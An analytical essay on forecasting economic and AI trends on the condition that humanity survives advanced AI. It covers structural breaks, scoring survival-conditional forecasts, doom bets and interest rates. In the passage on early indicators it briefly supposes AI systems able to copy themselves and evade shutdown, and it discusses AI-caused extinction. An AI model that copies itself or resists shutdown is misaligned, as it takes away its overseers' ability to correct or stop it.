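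Their evidence is a good guide to a stall, in which people gradually learn to use the AI they already have. It is a weaker guide to worlds where AI systems can start and run companies themselves, because those companies would not have to wait for old firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such worlds are coming, and they don't share the pessimist's view that survival is unlikely. If they are right, the pessimist has survived because her argument was wrong, and she should keep most of her trends.

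### Which trend is fundamental?

The procedure starts from the driver of a trend, but a forecaster needs a theory to identify the driver. Two readings of the same AI data differ because they assume different drivers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation treats AI's contribution to research as the driver. *METR Time Horizons*, written earlier in 2026, predicts that tenfold yearly growth in task length will slow down in 2026 or 2027, because it treats reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards success, as the driver. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on such training can increase that spending tenfold by reallocating the budget. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double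 it without a larger budget.

Whether a trend has changed depends on what the forecaster counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue.

The choice of measure can matter even more. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports figures OpenAI has published for how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The figures hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply by GPT-6.2. A forecaster who treated this as the fundamental measure would have thought in 2025 that AI had stalled, while later stages of training were making models much more capable. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that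 the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

The same difficulty affects the estimate of survival, because choosing a comparison can mean assuming the conclusion. Someone might expect AI to do no lasting harm because many other feared technologies did none, but this assumes that AI belongs with those technologies, which the pessimist denies. The pessimist might extrapolate from species that lost control of their environment to a more capable one, which assumes that AI will be to humans what the more capable species was to them.

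A forecaster can limit the damage from a wrong theory by sorting her trends separately under each theory she takes seriously. In the table, population in a stall has the same mark whether spending or AI labour drives AI progress. The mark for AI progress under an enforced halt differs, because if AI labour drives progress, AI systems still in use could go on improving the software around them. Where the marks differ, she needs evidence about what causes the trend, and better data on the trend itself may not help.

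## Forecasting methods that still work after a break

When a trend breaks, a forecaster needs another way to predict the same quantity, and her options depend on whether the break has already happened. An economist working three years after a halt in AI development has three years of data from the new conditions and well-tested econometric methods for using them. An economist forecasting that world today has no such data, so she has to rely on earlier breaks, separate forecasts for each route to survival, and reasoning from causes.

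### When the break has already happened

Some changes in an economy do little harm to forecasts. Suppose a model predicts household spending as an average level plus half of any unusual income. If households start spending 80% of unusual income, its forecasts are wrong only in years when income is unusual, and they are too high about as often as too low. If the average level of spending falls instead, the forecasts are too high every year. In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that most of the serious forecast failures are caused by location shifts, their term for changes in the average level or growth rate of a series.

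Many standard models prolong these failures because they assume that a series will return to its old level. Suppose a firm's sales fall permanently from 100 to 80, and its model assumes that half of any gap from the old level will close within a year. The model predicts 90, sales stay at 80, and the model predicts 90 again. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Seeing into the Future*, plot successive forecasts of American output around the 2008 recession. The forecasts kept pointing back up towards the old path while output fell.

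The simplest remedy is to start each forecast from the latest figure. Suppose the logarithm of a country's output has followed a straight line and then falls permanently by 0.20, a loss of about 18%. A forecaster who keeps extending the old line will forecast 0.20 too high every year from then on. If she instead adds the usual growth to the latest value, she misses by 0.20 in the year of the fall, but her later forecasts are accurate again.

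Forecasters commonly adjust for a break in two ways. Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Differencing predicts the change from one year to the next instead of the level, so a permanent fall in the level affects only one year's change. With a straight trend line, both give the same forecast. If the growth rate has shifted, the forecaster can difference again, which assumes next year's growth will equal this year's.

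These methods are less accurate when nothing has broken. If the noise around the trend is independent from year to year, the error of a forecast from the trend line is just next year's noise. A forecast from the latest value also includes this year's noise, so its error variance is twice as large. With typical noise of 0.05, the typical error rises from 0.05 to 0.07. After the fall of 0.20, the typical error of the latest-value forecast stays at 0.07, while that of the old line rises to 0.21. In the years after a break, starting from the latest value is better whenever the shift is larger than the typical noise. Hendry (2005) describes the same trade-off in forecasts of British money holdings, where extra differencing reduces bias but adds some variance.

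A forecaster can compromise by correcting for the average of her last four errors. In normal times this raises the error variance by only a quarter, but she adjusts more slowly. After the fall, her forecasts are too high by 0.15 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.05 in the third, and are on track from the fourth.

She should also check what her growth forecasts imply for the level of output. If she predicts growth half a percentage point too low every year, each year's error looks small, but after twenty years she has underestimated output by about 10%.

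### How much old data to keep

The forecaster also has to estimate the new growth rate, and a few years of data may not be enough. Suppose growth averaged 3% before the break and has averaged 2% since, with a standard deviation of 2 points from year to year. If she uses only the four years since the break, the expected squared error of her estimate is 1.0. If she adds the last four years before it, her estimate is half a point too high on average but much less noisy, and the expected squared error drops to 0.75. If growth had fallen by five points instead of one, adding even one old year would have raised the expected squared error from 1.0 to 1.8.

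Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann used this trade-off to develop a method for choosing how far back the data should go. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) extends the method by using all the data but weighting each period between breaks separately, which reduced prediction errors in the paper's simulations.

A forecaster often won't know exactly when the break happened or how large it was, so she can make forecasts from windows of several lengths and average them, as Pesaran and Timmermann proposed. Averaging across methods can help too. In simulations that Castle and Hendry report, the average of an econometric model, a method that adapts quickly to shifts, and a very simple model often came close to the lowest error available. They advise discarding very bad methods before averaging.

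### How these methods did in real crises

Castle and Hendry compare a conventional method with a quickly adapting one on British output from 2008 to 2012. The adaptive method had a much smaller bias and mean squared error. They warn against using it to set policy, because it forecasts well without explaining anything about the economy.

The pandemic was a harsher test. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 4.4% in March and 14.7% in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' initial figures for each month. The table compares three simple rules for forecasting the following months.

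| Rule | Forecast for April 2020 | Forecast for May 2020 | Average miss, May to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to February's level | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.4 points |
| Repeat last month's figure | 4.4% | 14.7% | 1.0 point |
| Continue last month's change | 5.3% | 25.0% | 2.2 points |
| Actual figure | 14.7% | 13.3% | |

None of the rules came close in April, because the forecasts were made before the shock. From May onwards, repeating the latest figure worked far better than expecting an immediate return to normal. Extrapolating the latest change produced a very large error in May, because it extended a single jump as if it were a trend.

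Over a longer horizon, the old level gave the better forecast. Unemployment was back to 3.9% by December 2021. A forecast for that month made in April 2020 would have been off by 0.4 percentage points using February's figure and by 10.8 using April's. Starting from the latest value treats every shock as permanent, but much of this one ended when businesses reopened. To choose between the two figures, a forecaster had to know why unemployment had risen. The latest figure can also be wrong, and *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) includes this problem in its analysis of these methods.

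### When the break lies ahead

Castle and Hendry note that no known method protects a forecast against shifts that happen after it is made, but a forecaster can still allow for the possibility. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) does this with a model based on earlier breaks. The model divides the past into regimes, each with its own typical behaviour. It uses how long those regimes lasted to estimate the chance that the present one will end in any given period, and how much they differed to estimate the distribution of possible new regimes. The forecast is an average over many possible futures, in which the present regime either continues or gives way to a new one drawn from that distribution.

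In tests on US Treasury bill rates, the model forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. The horizon matters because a break becomes more likely as the forecast period gets longer. If the chance of a break is 5% each year, a forecaster can almost ignore it when predicting next year. Over thirty years, however, there is a 79% chance of at least one break, and a forecast that assumes none will give far too narrow a range.

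The model can only learn from breaks in its data. The history of Treasury bills includes bouts of inflation and changes in central bank policy, but the US government kept paying its debts throughout. A world where people survived because civilisation collapsed would be very different from anything in those data. The 5% would also need adjusting, because assuming survival can make a break much more likely.

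She can widen the evidence by assembling a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one she wants to forecast. For a severe economic collapse, she might start with these:

- American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and regained its 1929 level in 1936.
- Russian output fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s and took until about 2007 to recover.
- Greek output fell by about a quarter after 2007 and had still not recovered in 2024.

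The falls in these cases were fairly similar in size, but the recovery times differed greatly. The cases might help her forecast a recession after the AI companies go bankrupt, but they would mislead her about a collapse that destroyed most technical knowledge, because all three countries kept their engineers and could trade with neighbours whose economies still worked.

### When an average describes none of the worlds

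Since the right data and reference class depend on why people survived, the forecaster should make a separate forecast for each route to survival. She can then average the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its route given survival. Suppose the economist sets today's output per person at 100 and expects it to be 50 in 2060 in the eight survival worlds with a halt and 1,000 in the two without. The weighted average is 240, which is far from what she expects in any of the ten worlds.

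Averaging helped in the simulations because each method imperfectly estimated the same future, so some of the errors cancelled. The 50 and the 1,000 are forecasts of different futures. Their average is right for calculating expected output but would be a poor basis for deciding how many power stations to build, so the economist should give her client both forecasts with their weights.

An average over survival worlds can describe a world where everyone dies. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, the LessWrong reply to MacAskill, gives an example in which superintelligent AI causes extinction if governments behave about as sensibly as expected. People might survive if governments behaved much worse and started a nuclear war over something minor, or much better and acted on early warnings. Averaging these survival worlds gives governments that behave about as sensibly as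 expected, which leads to extinction.

### Working out an unfamiliar world from its causes

For routes with no useful precedents, a forecaster can assume one change and work out its consequences with theories that should still apply. The most thorough attempt is *The Age of Em* (2016), a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a world where people can copy human brains into software. He calls the copies "ems".

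In passages that Econlib quotes, Hanson says he looks for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, whether or not he would like the result. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he judges the book by how well it applies the standard academic consensus to its assumptions.

Hanson's argument about wages is an example of the method. Copying ends the scarcity of skilled workers, so employers can keep adding copies of a good lawyer as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Competition between the copies then pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the computer hardware. The same happens in every other job, so most of the extra pay for being clever or talented disappears. Since lawyers no longer cost much more than janitors, employers hire relatively more lawyers. This holds, he says, only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves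 and they do not organise to avoid competing with one another.

Ordinary humans can't compete at such wages, but Hanson expects them to live comfortably on their investments, because they own the land, shares and patents from which the new economy grows.

He assumes that this economy doubles every month, partly because of how quickly machines could be manufactured. In a passage in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If machines could make the other half as quickly, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks.

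The other reason is historical. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In a later passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he suggests that another such transition would speed growth up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy which now doubles in about fifteen years would double in a week to a month. A speedup of that size would give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months.

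The reference class has two members, the changes from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The 2000 paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump. A participant in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that formal models of such poor data reveal more than an informal argument would.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, makes ten criticisms of the book in the Bet On It essay. He thinks the growth estimate is its weakest claim. Zoning laws, scarce materials and any job that ems do badly could each slow the economy, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replies that standard models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. This reply, like the arguments of Erdil and Besiroglu, supports a large acceleration but doesn't establish a doubling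 time of one month.

Caplan also objects to Hanson's frequent argument that ems will act as people do because they are copies of people. Caplan thinks employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. If they chose humble workaholics with few interests outside work, ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide. This objection is more serious than a dispute over the growth rate, because much of the book's detail depends on comparing ems with people.

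Caplan also questions whether ordinary humans would retire comfortably. Ems think so fast that they live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, humans would face a risk of around 40% a year. A forecaster might therefore have to count many worlds with ems as worlds where humanity doesn't survive. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that six of the ten objections are mainly about his choice of words, but the risk of expropriation is substantive.

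Detailed conclusions are especially likely to be wrong when they depend on long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 90% chance of being right given the earlier ones, a conclusion two steps from the assumption has an 81% chance of being right, and one ten steps away has a 35% chance. The wage argument needs few steps, and it isn't specific to brain emulations. If people survive in a world where they control AI systems that can do every human job, the argument would apply to those systems too, subject to similar conditions. Claims about em culture need many more steps, so they should carry much less weight.

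### How well people forecast decades ahead

There is little good evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds past studies hard to learn from, partly because many old forecasts were too vague to check.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few tests with precise forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers scored the last of the answers in 2022.

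They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. These are the average scores at 25 years.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Same probability for every case, equal to the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
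| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists comfortably beat the rule that used the true frequency, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear specialists' score hardly changed as they forecast further ahead, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five. For borders, scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

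They adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what these are. Borders, however, change for many reasons that vary from place to place. By this reasoning, a forecaster can say more about which countries could still make advanced computer chips after a halt than about which governments would still hold together, because making the chips takes rare machines and skills.

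The evidence for this is thin. Only three countries declared themselves nuclear powers, there were 47 forecasters, and the researchers chose slow-moving questions that people had some hope of answering. The period was also fairly calm. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% among the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, if someone had.

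Even an excellent forecasting record doesn't show that someone can forecast on the assumption of survival. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers. Both would receive the same score whatever happened, but they would give very different answers to someone who asked how likely the regime was to have the bomb if it survived.

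## Getting and scoring forecasts that count only if people survive

A forecaster normally receives her score or winnings once everyone knows the outcome. If the outcome is human extinction, nobody is left to score or pay her, so she can be rewarded for a forecast about extinction only if it doesn't happen.

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, put that question to users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of public events. By October 2025 about 1,800 of them had answered, and their combined estimate was 1%. Suppose one of them really thinks the chance is 20%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she gets 0.04 if she enters 20% and people survive, but a perfect 0 if she enters 0%. If people don't survive, she gets no score. Whatever she believes, 0% scores best. Many users probably answer honestly anyway, but the score gives them no reason to.

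Betting markets have the same problem. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck points out that people who bet on extinction on Manifold, a play-money betting site, can't win without being dead. Those who bet against it can win, but only a small return after a long wait. If the market put extinction by 2040 at 5%, a bet against it would earn about 5% in total over fourteen years. Traders on one Manifold market found an exception. Its rules refer to biological humans, so people who bet on extinction could collect if everyone had become an upload.

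### 60% or 43%

The payout problem also distorts forecasts on questions that don't mention extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2040 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 50% chance that people will be extinct by then. For simplicity, suppose she also thinks that people will survive if it doesn't. Out of 100 worlds, 30 have AI and survivors, 30 have AI and no survivors, and 40 have survivors but no AI. Her probability of AI before 2040 falls from 60% to 30/70, or 43%, if she assumes survival.

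If a website asks her only whether AI will arrive before 2040, and gives out scores in 2040, she does best to enter the lower figure. For an answer p, her expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p²,

which is smallest when p is 0.3/0.7. The 30 worlds without survivors drop out because she never receives a score in them. But if the website scores the question on the day AI arrives, and extinction comes some years later, she can collect in all 60 worlds with AI, and 60% becomes the best answer again.

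So if a question doesn't state the condition, the same person could reasonably give either answer. An optimist who expects no extinction and gives AI a 43% chance of arriving might enter the same number as she does, although they disagree by 17 percentage points about whether it will arrive.

### How platforms and surveys word the condition

Metaculus has a format that states the condition, called a "conditional pair". It links two yes-or-no questions, and users forecast one under each possible answer to the other. Once the site knows which condition came true, it annuls the forecasts that assumed the opposite and scores the rest. If the condition were "humanity survives to 2040", our forecaster should enter 43% for AI. Annulment in worlds without survivors would not hurt her score, because her forecast assumed survival.

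However, only Metaculus's administrators can resolve questions, so forecasters are scored only if Metaculus survives as well as humanity. This rules out most worlds where people survive because civilisation collapsed, and a forecaster who cares about her score has little reason to think about those worlds.

Many forecasting questions don't specify whether they count only if people survive. An older version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires an AI system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an Atari game, but doesn't specify what happens if humanity has died out. Other questions count only if everyone dies, so nobody can be scored. For example, Metaculus (2022) asks when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, and the estimate is February 2046.

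Expert surveys don't depend on payouts in the same way, but their wording matters just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of 339 AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026, it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that general AI exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It then asked for the year, if that happened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, assuming agreement, a median year of 2050.

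A newspaper could easily report this as "experts expect general AI by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%, so the figures imply that it is more likely than not to arrive later or never. Experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming agreement. On a rough calculation, the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (The calculation treats the median answers as if they came from one person.)

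The panel's condition also differs from survival. If general AI killed everyone soon after it arrived, there would be no panel left to agree that it existed. Someone who expects general AI to do this if it arrives early, and who takes the question literally, should leave out those cases and give a later year.

The survey's wording also caused trouble in an earlier round. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked what share of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" to describe AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would put the probability that most of them will choose it near zero. The institute revised the report after the criticism.

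Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* returns all bets if humanity dies out. In one copy of the market, traders gave 42% to an AI winter, 30% to benign superintelligence, 15% to an international moratorium and 13% to other reasons. These figures are not directly comparable to the posteriors in the route table, because some of the market's categories are broader than their names suggest. The market's creator later ruled that "AI winter" covers every world without superintelligence or serious political restraint, even one where superintelligence still seems close, so the 42% includes worlds where AI progress never stalled. He also ruled that a superintelligence counts as benign even if it has killed many people, as long as some are left.

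### Scoring forecasters against one another

One way to score forecasts without waiting until 2100 is to reward forecasters for predicting each other. In reciprocal scoring, two groups answer the same question, and members of each earn more the closer they come to the other group's median answer. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the truth is the natural answer to converge on.

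In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, and later exchanged arguments with members of the other group. They gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

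The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 2.1% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The reciprocal scores could show which forecasters understood the other group, but not which group was right.

This weakness is hard to remove. Suppose a participant has good reasons to put the chance of extinction at 10% but expects the others to say 0.4%. She scores best by predicting 0.4%, and if the others have made the same mistake, the method rewards her for repeating it. The tournament reduced the damage by also asking participants for their own beliefs, though no one could ever score those.

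In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. Besides giving probabilities, forecasters could predict which questions or explanations their peers would find most useful. Karger and his colleagues think gains that reached only one to five years ahead would still be worthwhile.

### Early indicators

A forecaster can earn ordinary scores on events that would happen before a catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, safety tests will find an AI system able to copy itself and evade shutdown. If they do, she would raise her extinction estimate to 24%, and if they don't, lower it to 4%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. In 2030 she can receive a score for her 30% forecast.

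A conditional tree extends this by adding further questions to each branch. To test the method, researchers wrote 75 questions with help from interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of extinction from AI by 2100. The new questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. This comparison relies on a small group predicting how their own opinions would change.

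A follow-up to the tournament shows that even a good indicator may do little to reduce disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. The institute expected the answer to close the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

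Indicators also don't let us score the most important forecasts. We can score our forecaster's 30%, but nobody will ever score her 24%, because it concerns extinction. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists markets on events such as an international moratorium by the end of 2033 or a military operation to slow AI development. These can pay out, but a trader still has to judge what a moratorium would mean for survival.

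Another idea is to let survivors judge. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, traders predict the probability that experts in 2100 will think people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The market stood at 38%. But those experts will know that humanity survived. A similar Manifold market is meant to correct for this by treating survival as a single observation and removing it. For example, if the experts' view is what three survivals and one extinction would suggest, they would put the chance of survival at 75%. Removing humanity's own survival leaves two survivals and one extinction, which lowers the chance to 67%.

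The correction is too small if the experts also know why people survived. If powerful AI turned out to be easy to control, they may think the pessimists of 2023 were foolish, and removing one observation won't change that opinion. There may be no experts left to credit the pessimists in worlds where they were right.

### Bets paid in advance

Someone who expects the world to end can still gain from a bet if she receives the money first. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date, so he could win even if AI had permanently taken control.

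The bet reveals less about their beliefs than it seems to. In a comment under the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and the bank could have collected only if the world still existed. The bank loan would have been better for him whether he put the chance of doom at 1% or at 99%. Caplan could have invested his $100, but the end of the world would have made those savings worthless to him too. He describes the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in thirteen years.

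The chance of doom matters more for someone who can't borrow elsewhere. If she values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, she should accept the bet if she puts survival below 50%, because she gets $100 for certain and pays $200 only if people survive. The other side still has to trust her to pay. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to turn Caplan's luck to humanity's advantage.

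In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns against AI development. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030, a real interest rate of about 19% a year or more. He also argues that people who expected doom would borrow as much as they could and spend it. But a pessimist who gives survival even a small chance may not want to be bankrupt if they survive.

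A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a different kind of bet. He had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. This differs from an ordinary loan because repayment depends on whether the surviving world contains such a system. Ignoring interest, and assuming both men care only about money they can spend afterwards, the terms are fair if 1% of surviving worlds contain one.

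### Interest rates as a forecast

If expecting doom makes people want to borrow, the effect should appear in the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post and later in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. People who expect to be dead have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders demand more interest. In a simple version of the standard model,

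real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of extinction.

This version assumes that when people become 1% richer, an extra dollar is worth 1% less to them. If impatience adds 1%, growth is 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. The rate rises to 11% if growth rises to 10%, or if growth stays at 2% but the risk of extinction becomes 8% a year. If people expected either change to begin in twenty years, the interest rate on a thirty-year loan would be about 5.7% a year, the average of twenty years at 3% and ten at 11%.

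Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. They also compared countries and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. By January 2025 their paper was titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), its message is that such AI isn't coming for some time if we believe the markets.

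The same post objects that economic growth can take more than one form. Having more of today's goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but growth can also bring goods that nobody can buy yet. If people expected a treatment that restored youth, they might save for it, which would push interest rates down.

Economic models differ on how much the expectation of transformative AI changes interest rates, and even on whether it raises or lowers them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will transfer wages to whoever controls AI systems, and that richer households will control more of them. His model produces interest rates of 10–16% before such AI arrives. In a newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.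 This could happen if people who fear losing their wages to AI want safe savings, however fast the economy grows.

Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors expect neither extinction nor an economic boom. High rates would also tell us little about the chance of survival, because the simple formula gives 11% in both cases. A trader who is right about extinction can profit from bonds only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to sell.

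### Common in survival worlds, but not the cause

Even an honest, well-scored conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose 500 worlds have capable governments, which usually license AI developers, and another 500 have weak governments, which usually don't. Suppose also that the chance of survival is 20% under capable governments and 2% under weak ones, whether or not developers are licensed.

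| Governments | Worlds | Worlds with licences | Survive with licences | Survive without licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 500 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Weak | 500 | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 82 | 28 |

Licences exist in 82 of the 110 survival worlds, or 75%. People survive in 16% of the worlds with licences and 6% of those without. A weak government would not improve its people's chance of survival by introducing licences. But a perfectly accurate forecaster would report these figures, and a reader might conclude from them that licences nearly triple the chance of survival.

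Conditional forecasts can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Governments are most likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe, so a market might correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives. Similarly, emergency shutdowns of AI systems might be rare in worlds where people survive because governments try them only when the danger is already extreme.

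This problem arises in the 2026 expert panel's forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute rightly says that such comparisons only partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Participants did give a causal reason, that governments and society would have less time to adapt. But worlds with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and slowing progress would not necessarily change either.

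To estimate the effect of a policy, a forecaster has to compare worlds that are alike except for the policy. In the table, that means comparing capable governments that have licences with capable governments that don't. Survival is 20% in both groups. She could also be asked what would happen if a coin toss decided whether a government introduced licences. No government is likely to toss the coin, so her answer probably couldn't be scored against a real outcome, but Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring partly for such counterfactual questions.

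## Deciding which worlds to plan for

A researcher has an idea for making AI systems safe that would take twenty years to develop. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that dangerous systems will take that long to arrive, but she decides to work on it anyway. She reasons that if they arrive sooner, everyone will die whatever she does, so she may as well assume that they will arrive late.

This makes some sense, because someone choosing between two actions can ignore any world in which both lead to the same result. If people were certain to die under fast progress, only slow progress would matter to her choice, and she could plan for it while still giving it a 10% chance.

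But "whatever she does" is probably false. Suppose that under slow progress her idea would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 60%. Under fast progress the chance is 3%, but she could raise it to 8% by helping companies monitor the systems they already have. Her idea adds 0.1 × 40, or 4 percentage points, to the overall chance of survival. The monitoring work adds 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 points, so it is slightly better even though people nearly always die under fast progress. She overlooked it because she rounded 8% down to zero.

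### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticised this way of planning in an April 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make AI safe, but he urged people to keep improving the odds without pretending they were good.

One of his objections is that someone who relies entirely on one particular piece of luck will probably be unprepared for a different one. He expects that if people survive, it will be because they faced their situation honestly, did what useful work they could, and were ready when something unexpected helped them.

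He also thinks surprises are more likely to hurt than to help. If engineers are badly wrong about how rockets work, their first rocket is much more likely to explode than to reach its target on half the expected fuel. He therefore lowers hopeful estimates sharply. A scheme that seemed sure to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have almost none. His rocket example supports lowering estimates somewhat, but he gives no record of past schemes that would justify lowering them this much.

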